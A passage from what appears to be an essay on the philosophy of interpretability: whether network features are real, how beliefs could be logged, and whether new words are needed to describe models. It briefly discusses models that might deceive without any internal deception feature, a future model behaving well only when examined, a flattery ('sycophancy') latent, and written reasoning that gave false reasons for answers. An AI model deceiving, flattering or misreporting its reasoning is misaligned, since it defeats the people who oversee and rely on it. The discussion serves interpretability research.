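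If a feature is a formula applied to the network's numbers, there is little point in asking whether it exists, since every such formula has a value. It is better to ask whether the formula is one of the few that a short and accurate account of the network needs. A realist can accept that question because it can have a right answer that nobody has found yet. But on this view, features are more like temperature than like electrons, and excluding circuit efficiency looks arbitrary, because a researcher who defined efficiency could calculate it from the network's numbers too.

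Some facts about a feature remain unobserved even after someone has defined it. Nobody can run every possible intervention on a large network, and what the feature stands for depends partly on things outside the network, such as which sentences are French. Simon and colleagues note that researchers can inspect every training example but have not yet found a simple description of the data.

### Success as evidence

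Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that there is no obvious test for whether the entities in an explanation are real, so they adapt Hilary Putnam's no-miracles argument. Successful scientific theories make accurate predictions about things nobody had observed when the theories were proposed. This would be a miracle if the theories were badly wrong, so the theories are probably close to the truth, and the things they posit probably exist.

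Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument both to networks and to researchers' explanations of them. A trained network is a bit like a theory because it condenses a lot of data and makes accurate predictions about new cases. Its internal states therefore probably correspond to things in the world. A researcher's explanation of the network is also like a theory. Suppose it accurately predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations meet Harding's three conditions for representing something. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation had nothing to do with how the network works. They conclude that people should be realists about features and that each ur-explanation is unique.

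One explanation they consider good enough is a 2023 account by Neel Nanda and colleagues of how a small network does modular arithmetic, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. They acknowledge that other explanations do worse, and that replacing part of a model with its explanation noticeably changes the model's performance.

The argument supports the claim that a successful explanation is roughly right, but not that it is the only right one. "The network triples h1" and "the network triples the latent on the diagonal" both predict the output for every ordinary sentence and pass every interchange intervention, and neither success is a miracle. A researcher can tell them apart by changing h2 alone, but a large network has far too many such pairs for anyone to check them all.

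Realists would have a better argument if separately trained networks kept learning the same units. Simon and colleagues review studies that find similar activations in networks with different designs and training goals, and even between vision models and language models, with the similarity growing as models improve. However, they also cite a 2026 finding that this apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Two networks can have similar activations overall without having the same set of features.

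### Using latents without believing in them

Joshi and colleagues describe how van Fraassen's constructive empiricism would apply to sparse autoencoders. A researcher can use latents to predict and control a model without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. She accepts the dictionary as a good way to organise her measurements and suspends judgement about anything beyond them.

Treating features as tools for prediction is attractive because a dictionary depends partly on the assumptions of whoever trained it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves stress that using any sparse autoencoder means assuming that features are linear and that few are active at once. Some popular designs also require assuming that a feature's activation is rarely both small and important. Two teams could end up with different lists of latents that rebuild the activations about equally well. A realist who takes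 the latents to be the model's features has to say that at least one list is wrong, even though there may be no measurement that shows which. An empiricist avoids this problem by using whichever list predicts better for the task.

It is harder to say where the empiricist's belief should stop. Van Fraassen drew the line at what a person could perceive unaided, but for networks the natural place to draw it is at the numbers anyone can print out, including those from interventions. Most of what a realist says about a feature is then about observable things. For example, "Removing this direction stops the French output" is a claim about numbers anyone can read, so the empiricist can believe it. The realist and the empiricist still disagree about whether the direction is one of the model's own units, but it is hard to think of an experiment for which they would predict different results.

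They would still write different papers. The empiricist would report that a latent is active on French text and that removing it changes the output, but would not say that the model has a concept of French.

Under the ontic condition, whether a paper counts as mechanistic interpretability may depend on its author's metaphysical beliefs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark in a footnote that people who doubt the reality of scientific entities may be able to give only non-ontic explanations. If so, a realist and an empiricist could run the same experiments and publish the same circuit, and only the realist's paper would count. A definition meant to sort research by its content shouldn't depend on those beliefs.

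### What all adequate descriptions share

Henri Poincaré argued in 1905 that scientific revolutions replace the things that theories posit but often keep the relations between them. For example, physicists still use Augustin Fresnel's equations for reflected light, though they have abandoned the aether in which he thought light travelled. Structuralists conclude that science gives us knowledge of relations, and that the nature of the things related is either unknowable or not settled by the evidence.

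Joshi and colleagues suggest reading research on hidden variables in the same way. Even when a method provably recovers such variables, it typically does so only up to certain changes, such as reordering or rescaling them. On the structuralist reading, researchers know only what stays the same under all the allowed changes. The variables themselves are a choice of coordinates, much as one can describe the same shape in Cartesian or polar coordinates.

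The toy network's alternative coordinates from the discussion of causal abstraction, u = h1 − h2 and v = h2, give an example.

| | Using h1 and h2 | Using u and v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English sentence | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| French sentence | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Output | 3 × h1 | 3 × (u + v) |
| A change that leaves the output alone | Add 1 to h2 | Add 1 to v and subtract 1 from u |

Both columns give the right output for every state. In the first, two numbers carry the information about French, but one of them has no effect on the output. In the second, only v carries it, and v affects the output. A structuralist would say that choosing between "h1 is the French feature" and "v is the French feature" is a choice of coordinates. In both descriptions, ordinary sentences produce only two states, the output rises from 0 to 3 between them, and changing the state in one direction leaves the output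 the same.

How much the adequate descriptions of a network have in common depends on what researchers can do to it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. The two look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, patching can distinguish h1 from h2 when probing can't. New kinds of experiment can rule out descriptions that used to look equally good.

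One objection is that not all coordinates are equally good for describing a network. Many layers replace negative numbers with zero in each neuron separately. That rule is simple when written in terms of neurons and messy in most other coordinates, which is a reason to think that neurons are special in those layers. A structuralist could reply that a messy description is still correct. But if she allows every correct description, however complicated the mapping, then by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. The adequate descriptions would then have almost nothing in common beyond the network's behaviour. So she needs some limit on complexity, which structuralism alone doesn't provide.

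Under this limited form of structuralism, a researcher may say that some part of the state controls the output. She may call one latent the French feature only if every adequate description contains that latent, though its position in the list and its scale may differ.

### Real patterns

Futrell and Mahowald take a view between realism and instrumentalism, drawn from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In their account of his idea of "real patterns", a pattern can be real rather than a convenient fiction even when it doesn't correspond neatly to any single underlying mechanism.

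The Game of Life, a well-known illustration, is a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A glider is an arrangement of five cells that reappears one square along the diagonal every four steps. Gliders aren't part of the rules, but someone who knows about them can predict where one will be in 400 steps without updating the grid step by step. Every cell can be observed at every step, as can every activation in a network.

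Futrell and Mahowald apply the idea to linguistic structures such as phrases. They argue that linguistic theory describes real patterns in language use, even if neither brains nor language models contain a dedicated circuit for each of its terms. In a reply to an earlier article by Futrell and Mahowald, Nefdt and Ladyman suggest that the pair have the idea backwards, because they describe a messy mechanism with a tidy theory, whereas in the Game of Life simple rules produce complicated patterns.

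They answer that beliefs are a better comparison. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, though they may never have thought about it. Probably nothing in their heads consistently corresponds to this belief, but attributing it to them predicts what they would say if asked. If a language model's grasp of grammar is like this, then "the model knows which noun is the subject" could be true even if no neuron, direction or latent stands for the subject.

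Another commentator, Millière, expects work on the insides of models to reveal which algorithms they use for language. Futrell and Mahowald welcome that work but doubt that it will give such clear-cut answers. They point out that anyone who requires a circuit that implements a linguistic function exactly won't find one in a brain either.

Real patterns justify saying that a model has some ability or knowledge, but they seldom show where in the model it is. The toy network behaves identically on every sentence to the version with h2 as a backup, which outputs 3 × max(h1, h2). The pattern "it tells French from other languages" is therefore equally real in both, but removing h1 affects only the original. Anyone who wants to edit a model needs patterns that hold under interventions as well as in ordinary behaviour.

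### Against a complete catalogue

A realist might hope that researchers will one day understand a whole network by listing all its features. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that this hope depends on claims that people often conflate.

The weak linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent some or many of their features as directions. The strong hypothesis is that they represent all, or the vast majority, this way. Monosemanticity is the further assumption that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If the strong hypothesis and monosemanticity are both true, a large enough catalogue of directions would describe everything the network does. Smith thinks the evidence supports the weak hypothesis well. Finding many more linear features would add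 little support for the strong one, because researchers have been looking for that kind of feature.

Perhaps few researchers explicitly hold the strong view, but Smith thinks researchers' plans often rely on it. For example, one proposal for making AI safe is to list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous. That works only if anything dangerous in the model would appear on the list.

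Smith doubts that the world divides into simple concepts that could be listed. If "dog" is simple, it isn't clear whether "greyhound" is another simple concept or a variation on the first. Making the dictionary larger may not help. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A large enough dictionary could instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "red circle". With ten properties of three values each, there would be 30 directions but 59,049 combinations. Smith notes that in the extreme case a dictionary could contain one latent for every piece of data, which would explain nothing.

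Some directions may also have a clear role in a network but no meaning outside it. Programmers, for example, use a variable to count how many times a loop has run. A network could contain something similar, and nobody would understand it from the texts that activate it most. Smith found a milder version of this problem in small Pythia language models. In the circuit he was studying, several latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but they were most active on texts that suggested something more specific. He concludes that a latent's meaning is its use in the network, which may differ between contexts.

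His most radical argument comes from Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations, such as a formula in a spreadsheet, from tacit ones. A chess player may have an explicit picture of the board, but something still has to use that picture to choose a move. If using an explicit representation always required another one, the chain would never end, so at some point the system must simply behave correctly. A network might therefore move knights correctly because of many small circuits and rules of thumb, with no direction that represents the rule for how knights move.

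Even the toy network stores knowledge of this sort. The weight from h1 to the output encodes the fact that French sentences get a 3. A dictionary trained on h1 and h2 would find a latent for French but none for "multiply by three".

Smith's most striking example is less convincing. AlphaZero, a chess program, may choose one move over another because it has searched many moves ahead and found better positions, even if nothing inside it represents that reason. But the search is ordinary software that runs around AlphaZero's neural network, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi would classify this as a fact about the system, not the model. Smith acknowledges that he would be fairly surprised to find a literal search like this in a language model's weights.

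The argument matters most for words such as "goal" and "deception". Bacteria behave much as if they were trying to leave many descendants, but they have no internal representation of that aim. If a model could likewise deceive people without representing deception internally, the absence of a deception feature would be very weak evidence that it does not deceive them. Finding such a feature could still be an important discovery. Smith, who works on sparse autoencoders, thinks they are useful for finding examples but objects to treating a list of features as a guarantee.

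The strong hypothesis is hard to test directly. A reader commenting on the essay points out that current methods can't distinguish a network that violates the hypothesis from one whose features are all directions people don't understand. Smith replies that the strong hypothesis seems to predict a fixed set of true features that good enough dictionaries should converge on. In 2024 he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

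### Measurable usefulness or full understanding

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues proposed a pragmatic programme for the field. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, judge methods by their results on those tasks, and give little weight to internal scores such as how sparse a dictionary is or how well it rebuilds the activations. For example, a team that wanted to detect deception might train a model to hide a fact and count how often each method uncovered it.

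On this view, a term is acceptable if using it leads to better results on such tasks, and nobody needs to settle whether features are real. Whether a term is acceptable then depends on the task. A probe on h2 flags French sentences perfectly, so calling h2 a French feature is acceptable for that task, but h2 is useless for stopping the network from outputting 3.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to the real goal, so the test must rule out explanations that would pass it but fail later. The probe on h2 could be one of these. If an unusual sentence set h1 to 1 and h2 to 0, the network would output 3 but the probe would detect nothing.

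A pragmatist can accept this objection and run more varied tests. The objection shows that usefulness in one setting is weak evidence of usefulness in another, which is a reason to study causes but not to be a realist. It is strongest when nobody can run the test that matters, as with a future model that behaves well whenever people examine it.

Leo Gao, lead author of OpenAI's 2024 paper on large sparse autoencoders, defends the more ambitious goal of finding circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a model's behaviour. This is a long-term bet that a deep understanding of mechanisms will still apply when models change, while methods that merely work today may not.

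This programme requires a much stricter vocabulary. A latent that predicts French, or that makes a model write French when someone steers along it, would not yet count as a "French feature". A researcher would first have to show how the network computes it, what later parts do with it, and that nothing important is missing from the account. In the toy network, removing h1 stops the output and h1 alone can produce it, so h1 is both necessary and sufficient, while h2 is neither.

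The pair h1 and h2 also passes this standard, because removing both stops the output and keeping both preserves it, so researchers have to ask for the smallest circuit as well. In the network with the backup, either activation alone is sufficient and neither is necessary, so only the pair meets both conditions. Large networks may contain many backups, so applying the standard strictly could produce circuits too big for anyone to understand.

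Futrell and Mahowald quote a more general objection to the ambitious programme from Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, who wrote in 2025 that it may be intractable to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. Futrell and Mahowald disagree, because linguists have found short and useful theories of something as complicated as language. But those theories are what Futrell and Mahowald call real patterns, which can succeed without identifying the mechanism that Gao wants to find.

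The two programmes are partly suited to different purposes. Although Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists, they accept that the best explanation depends on how precise it has to be and what people want to do with it. Someone who monitors a model can use a rougher account than someone who has to guarantee its safety. A term can therefore be precise enough for one purpose but not another. "Deception feature" is a reasonable label for a probe that raises an alarm for people to investigate, provided its users know how often it is wrong. Declaring a model honest because the same probe raised no alarm would require an account of every other way the model could deceive, including those that no single direction represents.

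## Whether existing human words can describe what a network does

People used everyday words such as "deception", "believes", "wants" and "understands" to describe one another long before neural networks existed. Some philosophers think researchers will need words like these to explain AI systems. Other people think the words mislead, and a group at Google DeepMind has proposed coining new ones.

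### Beliefs and goals

The philosopher David Chalmers argues for using familiar words such as "believe" and "want". These words describe propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside", and a propositional attitude is a stance towards one, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be, supposing that it is for the sake of argument, or thinking it 50% likely. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that these attitudes are central to how people explain and predict one another, and he expects them to be central to explaining AI systems too.

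A list of the concepts active in a model would leave out too much. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either. If a system that assesses loans represents the proposition that banks often refuse people from a certain group, it matters a great deal whether that is one of the system's beliefs or one of its goals.

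Chalmers challenges researchers to do "thought logging", which means building a program that takes the computational facts about an AI system and lists its attitudes over time. In his small example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, a judgement (held with 80% confidence) that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A fuller log would also record which attitudes were reasons for others and which internal mechanisms produced them.

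The log could never be complete, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. One solution is to record only currently active judgements, which a network would hold in its activations. That leaves out standing beliefs, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. A network would hold its standing beliefs in its weights.

The project comes from a thought experiment that David Lewis published in 1974. Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind, and asked how one could work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Researchers have nearly all the physical facts about a network, which nobody will ever have about a person, but they still lack a complete theory of how to get from those facts to attitudes such as belief and desire. Existing theories mostly rely on what a state carries information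 about and how the system uses it, which are also Harding's first two conditions for "represents".

Even a complete printout of the network might not be enough to determine what it believes, because on most popular theories, what a mental state is about depends partly on the surroundings. "Water" refers to H₂O when we use it, but it would refer to something else on a planet where a different clear liquid filled the rivers. If that is right, "believes" does not meet the requirement that a term name something located entirely in the network. Chalmers suggests including facts about the environment where they are available, and otherwise settling for descriptions like "the clear liquid around here".

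### What could fill the log

Chalmers assesses four existing methods. The first, causal tracing, is a form of patching. Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and disrupted the activations for the tower's name, so that the model no longer completed the sentence with "Paris". They then restored the original activations in different layers and found that a middle layer was especially important for bringing "Paris" back. After they retrained that layer, the model produced "Rome" instead, and even produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

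Editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome has only some of the effects we would expect from changing a belief. A person who had come to believe that the tower was in Rome would probably complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", but the edited model didn't. The method also tests one fact at a time, so it can't find a belief that nobody thought to look for.

Probes can extract whole propositions as well as single concepts. Feng and colleagues trained some probes to identify the names and countries in a text and another to match them, producing a list of propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". This seems closer to a thought log than the other methods Chalmers discusses. But to train such probes, researchers have to know which propositions are true, which is easy in a made-up miniature world and much harder in the real one. It is also unclear how to train a probe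 for goals without already knowing some of the system's goals.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of propositions in advance. Chalmers discusses one that researchers trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It has 34 million latents, of which only about 100 are active at a time. Running it alongside the model would log the active latents for every word. At best, most of these would represent concepts rather than propositions, since there are far too many propositions for each to have its own latent. Some may not represent concepts either. One latent, labelled "sycophancy", is active when the model flatters the user, but people can flatter without having the concept of flattery, so the latent may mark a habit instead.

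The remaining method is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. This reasoning is already in sentences, which sometimes state goals and probabilities, so nobody has to decode it. But Chalmers cites a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which the written reasoning often gave false reasons for a model's answers. Even an accurate text would probably leave out many of the attitudes that mattered.

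### When a state counts as a belief

Many people deny that AI systems have minds, and so deny that they can have beliefs. Chalmers avoids this dispute by introducing "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims for 70.

Words like "judgement" and "goal" are very easy to apply to a network. When h1 is 1 in the toy network, this could be logged as "Judgement: this sentence is French", because h1 carries that information, or as "Goal: output 3", because h1 causes that output. Nothing in the network makes one entry more correct than the other.

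Belief and goal are still hard to separate in a slightly larger network. Suppose a new activation, g, is 1 when the user asks the network to mark French sentences and 0 when the user asks it to mark the others. The network outputs 3 if h1 and g are equal and 0 if they differ, so it always marks the right sentences. The output rule treats h1 and g the same way, so we can't tell from their use which is the belief and which is the goal. They differ only in where they come from, since h1 depends on the sentence and g on the request. Even if we used that difference to call h1 the belief and g the goal, someone could still call g a belief about what the user wants.

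The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set a stricter standard in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They propose four conditions for calling an internal state of a language model belief-like:

- Accuracy: the state generally matches the truth on matters where we would expect the model to get things right.
- Coherence: the state treats related propositions consistently, so that it doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true.
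- Uniformity: the state works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state when it produces its output.

In the original toy network, h2 fails the last condition. h1 meets the conditions on accuracy and use, but the network deals with only one proposition, so there is little for coherence or uniformity to apply to. That seems right, because part of what makes something a belief is how it fits with other beliefs. For example, the model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome changed its answers as if it had acquired a belief, but the change didn't extend to closely related sentences.

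### Features as a kind of understanding

"Understands" is harder to define. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding is seeing connections, and propose three levels. A model has conceptual understanding when a feature connects the many ways something can appear. It understands the state of the world when it connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. It has principled understanding when a circuit replaces memorised facts with the rule behind them.

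Their evidence for the last level includes networks that memorise their training examples and then, much later in training, abruptly begin to get new cases right. Measures of a network's internal complexity rise while it memorises and fall as it starts to generalise, which suggests that it has learned something simpler than a list of examples.

One paper's main example of conceptual understanding is a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that researchers named after the Golden Gate Bridge. It is active on pictures of the bridge and descriptions of it in many languages, and it reaches its highest values only for that bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge whatever the topic. Asked for the most calorific food at McDonald's, it answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself." The answer is odd evidence for understanding, but it only has to show that the latent affects the output.

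h1 in the toy network passes all the same tests, so by this standard a network with two activations has a conceptual understanding of French. Beckmann and Queloz could accept this, since they are describing the most basic level and are careful to call features "functionally analogous" to human concepts. But a reader who hears that a network understands French will probably expect it to be able to translate a menu.

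They also acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether sparse autoencoders find a model's genuine features, and that some features won't correspond to any human concept. They stress that the understanding they describe differs radically from human understanding. They recommend that researchers stop treating whether models understand as a yes-or-no question and develop conceptions that fit these systems better.

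### Wishful names

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against naming parts of a program with words like "understand", which he called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a part UNDERSTAND may come to feel that the program understands something, although the program would run identically if the part had any other name. He suggested naming the part G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it had something to do with understanding.

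*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews more recent complaints of this kind. Mitchell applies McDermott's point to programs with "vision" or "reasoning" modules. Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling a model's written-out steps "reasoning traces". They argue that the phrase has led even experts to overestimate models, and they prefer "intermediate computations". Mills and Angell dislike "hallucination" because it suggests that a model perceives the world and has stopped perceiving it accurately. They propose "mirage", which attributes the illusion to the user. Ibrahim and Cheng used an automated measure to show that human-like descriptions are becoming more common in the abstracts of computer science papers.

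Evidence is mixed on whether such wording changes what people think. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment in which describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument affected how people divided the blame for harm between the system and its makers. They also cite a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, in which people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more feeling were slightly less likely to. That study measured beliefs people already held, so it doesn't show whether changing the wording would affect their trust.

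A familiar name can suggest properties nobody has tested. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron whose activation is 1 on French newspaper articles and 0 on English ones, and calls it the French neuron. The name suggests that the activation will also be 1 on "Le chat dort". But the neuron might respond to accented letters, which are common in French newspapers but absent from this sentence. Similarly, calling a model's written steps "reasoning" suggests that changing one of them would change the answer. Researchers can test that, and the word becomes more defensible each time a model passes.

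Neutral names also have drawbacks. "Intermediate computations" is accurate, but it describes every activation in the network, so readers can't tell which computations the author means. The alternative metaphors aren't neutral. Some people compare language models to libraries to avoid suggesting a mind, but Lederman objects that models also recombine and transform what they have absorbed. Freire and colleagues accept mental words as shorthand, provided that authors say exactly what the words cover.

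### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) prefer to coin new words in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Their premise is that humans and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts look alike. In 2017, for example, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single activation that correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. This is close to McDermott's advice, except that the new name still suggests which human concept it resembles.

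They also think that words naturally settle at a useful level of detail. Nobody has a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one particular table, because it would rarely come up, and very general words like "thing" are too vague to be much use in conversation. A new word such as "doomscroll" stays in use because its level of detail is between the two. People can also combine it with words they already have.

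Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. Before its first layer, a language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers train the embedding of the new word and leave everything else alone:

1. They add a word w to the vocabulary and give it the embedding of an existing word as a starting point.
2. They write prompts that contain w in ordinary sentences.
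3. For each prompt x, they collect a response y_c that has the property they want w to mean, and a response y_r that lacks it.
4. They adjust the new embedding, E_w, little by little to reduce the average of a loss L(x, y_c, y_r) over all the examples.

The loss falls when the chosen response, y_c, becomes more probable relative to the rejected response, y_r. A common version of this loss can also fall when both responses become less probable, as long as y_r drops further. In early trials this made the model produce garbled text, so an added term rewards raising the probability of y_c itself. Since the model's own weights never change, it behaves exactly as before on any prompt that doesn't contain the new word.

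### Length, variety and "good"

The researchers first tested length, using a small version of Gemma that had trouble writing long answers. They took 700 instructions and asked for either 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000. A larger model, Gemini, wrote the preferred responses for training, and they told it how many words to add or remove until the length was right. They then trained a new word to replace "ensure" in the sentence that set the length. On new instructions, Gemma never met the length requirement with "ensure" but met it much more often with the new word. For example, a tiramisu recipe that had been 344 words too short reached the required length, partly because Gemma added advice about using too little powdered sugar, although powdered sugar wasn't among the ingredients.

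The second test measured how varied Gemma's answers were when it had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Someone guessing at random has a 69% chance of hitting the right number within 10 guesses, and over 99% within 40. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 guesses. The researchers trained a word on pairs of different answers that Gemini gave in succession to the same instruction, with the later answer as the chosen response and the earlier one as the rejected response. With this word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses became far more varied, although the training examples were general instructions and not guessing games.

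Both of these words convey a human concept to the machine. A third, "good_M", was meant to convey a machine concept to humans. Gemma rated several of its own responses to each instruction from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained the word on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. Gemma gave its responses to requests for an "extremely good_M" answer an average rating of 3.8, against 3.2 for "extremely not good_M". "Extremely good_M" produced effusive language, and "extremely not good_M" could produce a refusal, although the researchers had never trained the negative. People therefore learned a little about what Gemma rates highly, but they did so by reading the responses and describing them in English.

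### Asking a model what its new word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked the model itself for the description. They trained new words for seven simple properties on a later version of Gemma, then asked it for synonyms and asked twelve more open-ended questions about each word. Gemini condensed the answers to the open-ended questions into a single instruction. To check a description, the researchers replaced the new word in the prompt with it and measured whether it had the same effect, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

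The scores below show how far each kind of wording moved Gemma's answers from their usual form toward the training examples, as a percentage of the gap between the two. For instance, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2, so a score of 100% would mean that the answers averaged 1.2 sentences.

| Property | New word (%) | Long description (%) | Best synonym (%) |
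| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

In an informal trial, one synonym for the word for single-sentence answers was "lack". This made little sense to the researchers, but when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened answers from a version of Gemini, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, because they affect models in a way that people wouldn't expect from their meaning.

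Some of the other odd synonyms may come from the embedding where training started. The researchers started the word for frequent use of "like" from the embedding of "single", and the synonyms they report for it are "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These seem to reflect the starting point rather than what the training changed, and they had almost no effect in the plug-in test. The flattery word also started from "single", and its synonyms included "unique" and "unrivaled". But asking for an "unrivaled" answer closed 25% of the gap, so it is hard to say how much of that list comes from the training.

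A description can also pass the plug-in test without being right. The researchers trained the wrong-answer word on deliberately incorrect answers. The long description of the word was an instruction to be unhelpful, truncate answers, or reply with a random string of characters. That instruction scored 127%, better than the word itself, presumably because a random string is as wrong as an answer can be, but it poorly describes what the training examples had in common.

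They also trained three words together, one each for short answers, answers with more numbers, and answers to which a version of Gemini would assign a higher probability. Few people could recognise the last property by reading. The word for it succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead. For short answers, the examples did better, succeeding 92% of the time compared with 74% for the word.

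### What four grandmasters learned

People would hardly want to learn Gemini's probabilities, so chess is a better test of whether machines have concepts that people lack and could use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the activations of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, for teachable concepts that were new to human chess. They then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world title of some kind.

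The players first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and finally attempted new positions based on the same concepts. The researchers measured how often each player chose AlphaZero's move before and after the lesson. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), had already reported that all four improved.

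Four players are too few to measure the size of the effect or to rule out that some of them just got used to the kind of position. Still, any improvement is interesting because these players are at the limit of human chess knowledge. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim cite the study as evidence that machine concepts can be alien yet learnable. The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, so the study is stronger evidence that the concepts exist than that people need new words for them.

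### Whether the new words are needed

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that the gap between models' concepts and ours should widen, because a superhuman system can by definition do things that people don't know how to do. They also expect models to remain sensitive to changes that mean nothing to people, such as a single irrelevant word in a prompt that completely alters the response. The opposing argument is that models have become much better at human tasks as they have grown, so their concepts may converge on ours.

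*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that probes could accurately read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, which was trained without human games. A superhuman system's concepts can therefore overlap a great deal with human ones and still include others. But the probes show only that the human concepts can be decoded from the network, so AlphaZero may not divide up the game the way players do.

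Another reply is that English is already sufficient, because a long enough description can express any concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim more or less accept this, but they think long descriptions would stifle communication. Without the word "house", people would have to explain what a house is every time they mentioned one, and they would have no easy way to form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for abbreviations, but it doesn't support the claim in their paper's title that existing words can't describe what a network does.

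The later experiments don't settle the matter either. Long English descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, not far behind the new words' 92%, and English can already name all seven properties, such as flattery. In the length experiment, English expressed the request clearly, but Gemma never wrote enough when the researchers asked in ordinary words. The new word made Gemma better at carrying out the request. A fair test would need a concept that people can't yet describe, and evidence that naming it helped them learn it.

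The most serious worry is that people can control a model with a word that nobody understands. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that referring to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. They would count a new word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful, such as by controlling the model. By that measure "lack" is a partial success, although nobody has explained why it makes answers shorter.

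Such a word may not name anything the model was already using, because its embedding is learned from examples that researchers chose. Like steering, the word may also control the model by pushing it into states that ordinary inputs never produce. In that case, the word wouldn't describe how the model normally works. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues noticed that training could make the new embeddings unusually large, and they experimented with a penalty to keep them closer to a normal size.

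### Concepts that nobody could learn

Both proposals assume that people can eventually understand what a network is doing, using existing words or new ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this assumption explicit. They write C_M for the set of concepts a machine uses and C_H for those humans understand. With effort or a good explanation, people could come to understand some of the concepts that are in C_M but not in C_H. The rest, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, would remain incomprehensible however well they were explained.

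One conjecture is that general AI systems built from neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. Its strong form, called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is that people can understand everything important about how such a system behaves. The weak form is that people can understand most of it. The conjecture draws on an analogy with the idea in computer science that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Perhaps minds above a certain level can likewise understand each other, given enough time and aids such as notes and concise explanations.

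Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the conjecture is true, and they leave others to make it precise. As it stands, it would be very hard to refute, because if people failed to understand some concept after years of trying, an optimist could always say that they needed more time or a better explanation. If even the weak form is false, Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that researchers should consider working on something other than mechanistic interpretability.

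In the AlphaZero study, Schut and colleagues found concepts that were new to human chess and that people could learn, which is some reason for optimism. But they deliberately looked for teachable concepts, so their results provide little evidence about how many others people could not learn.

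## How a feature's name is tested

A large dictionary has millions of latents, too many to name by hand, so researchers have language models name them in ordinary words such as "coffee". Whether such a name belongs in an explanation depends on how well people can check it. The different views about vocabulary start to lead to different practical advice on this question.

### How a language model writes a label

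Automated labelling usually goes like this:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record where the latent is active.
2. They show a language model some of the passages that activate the latent most.
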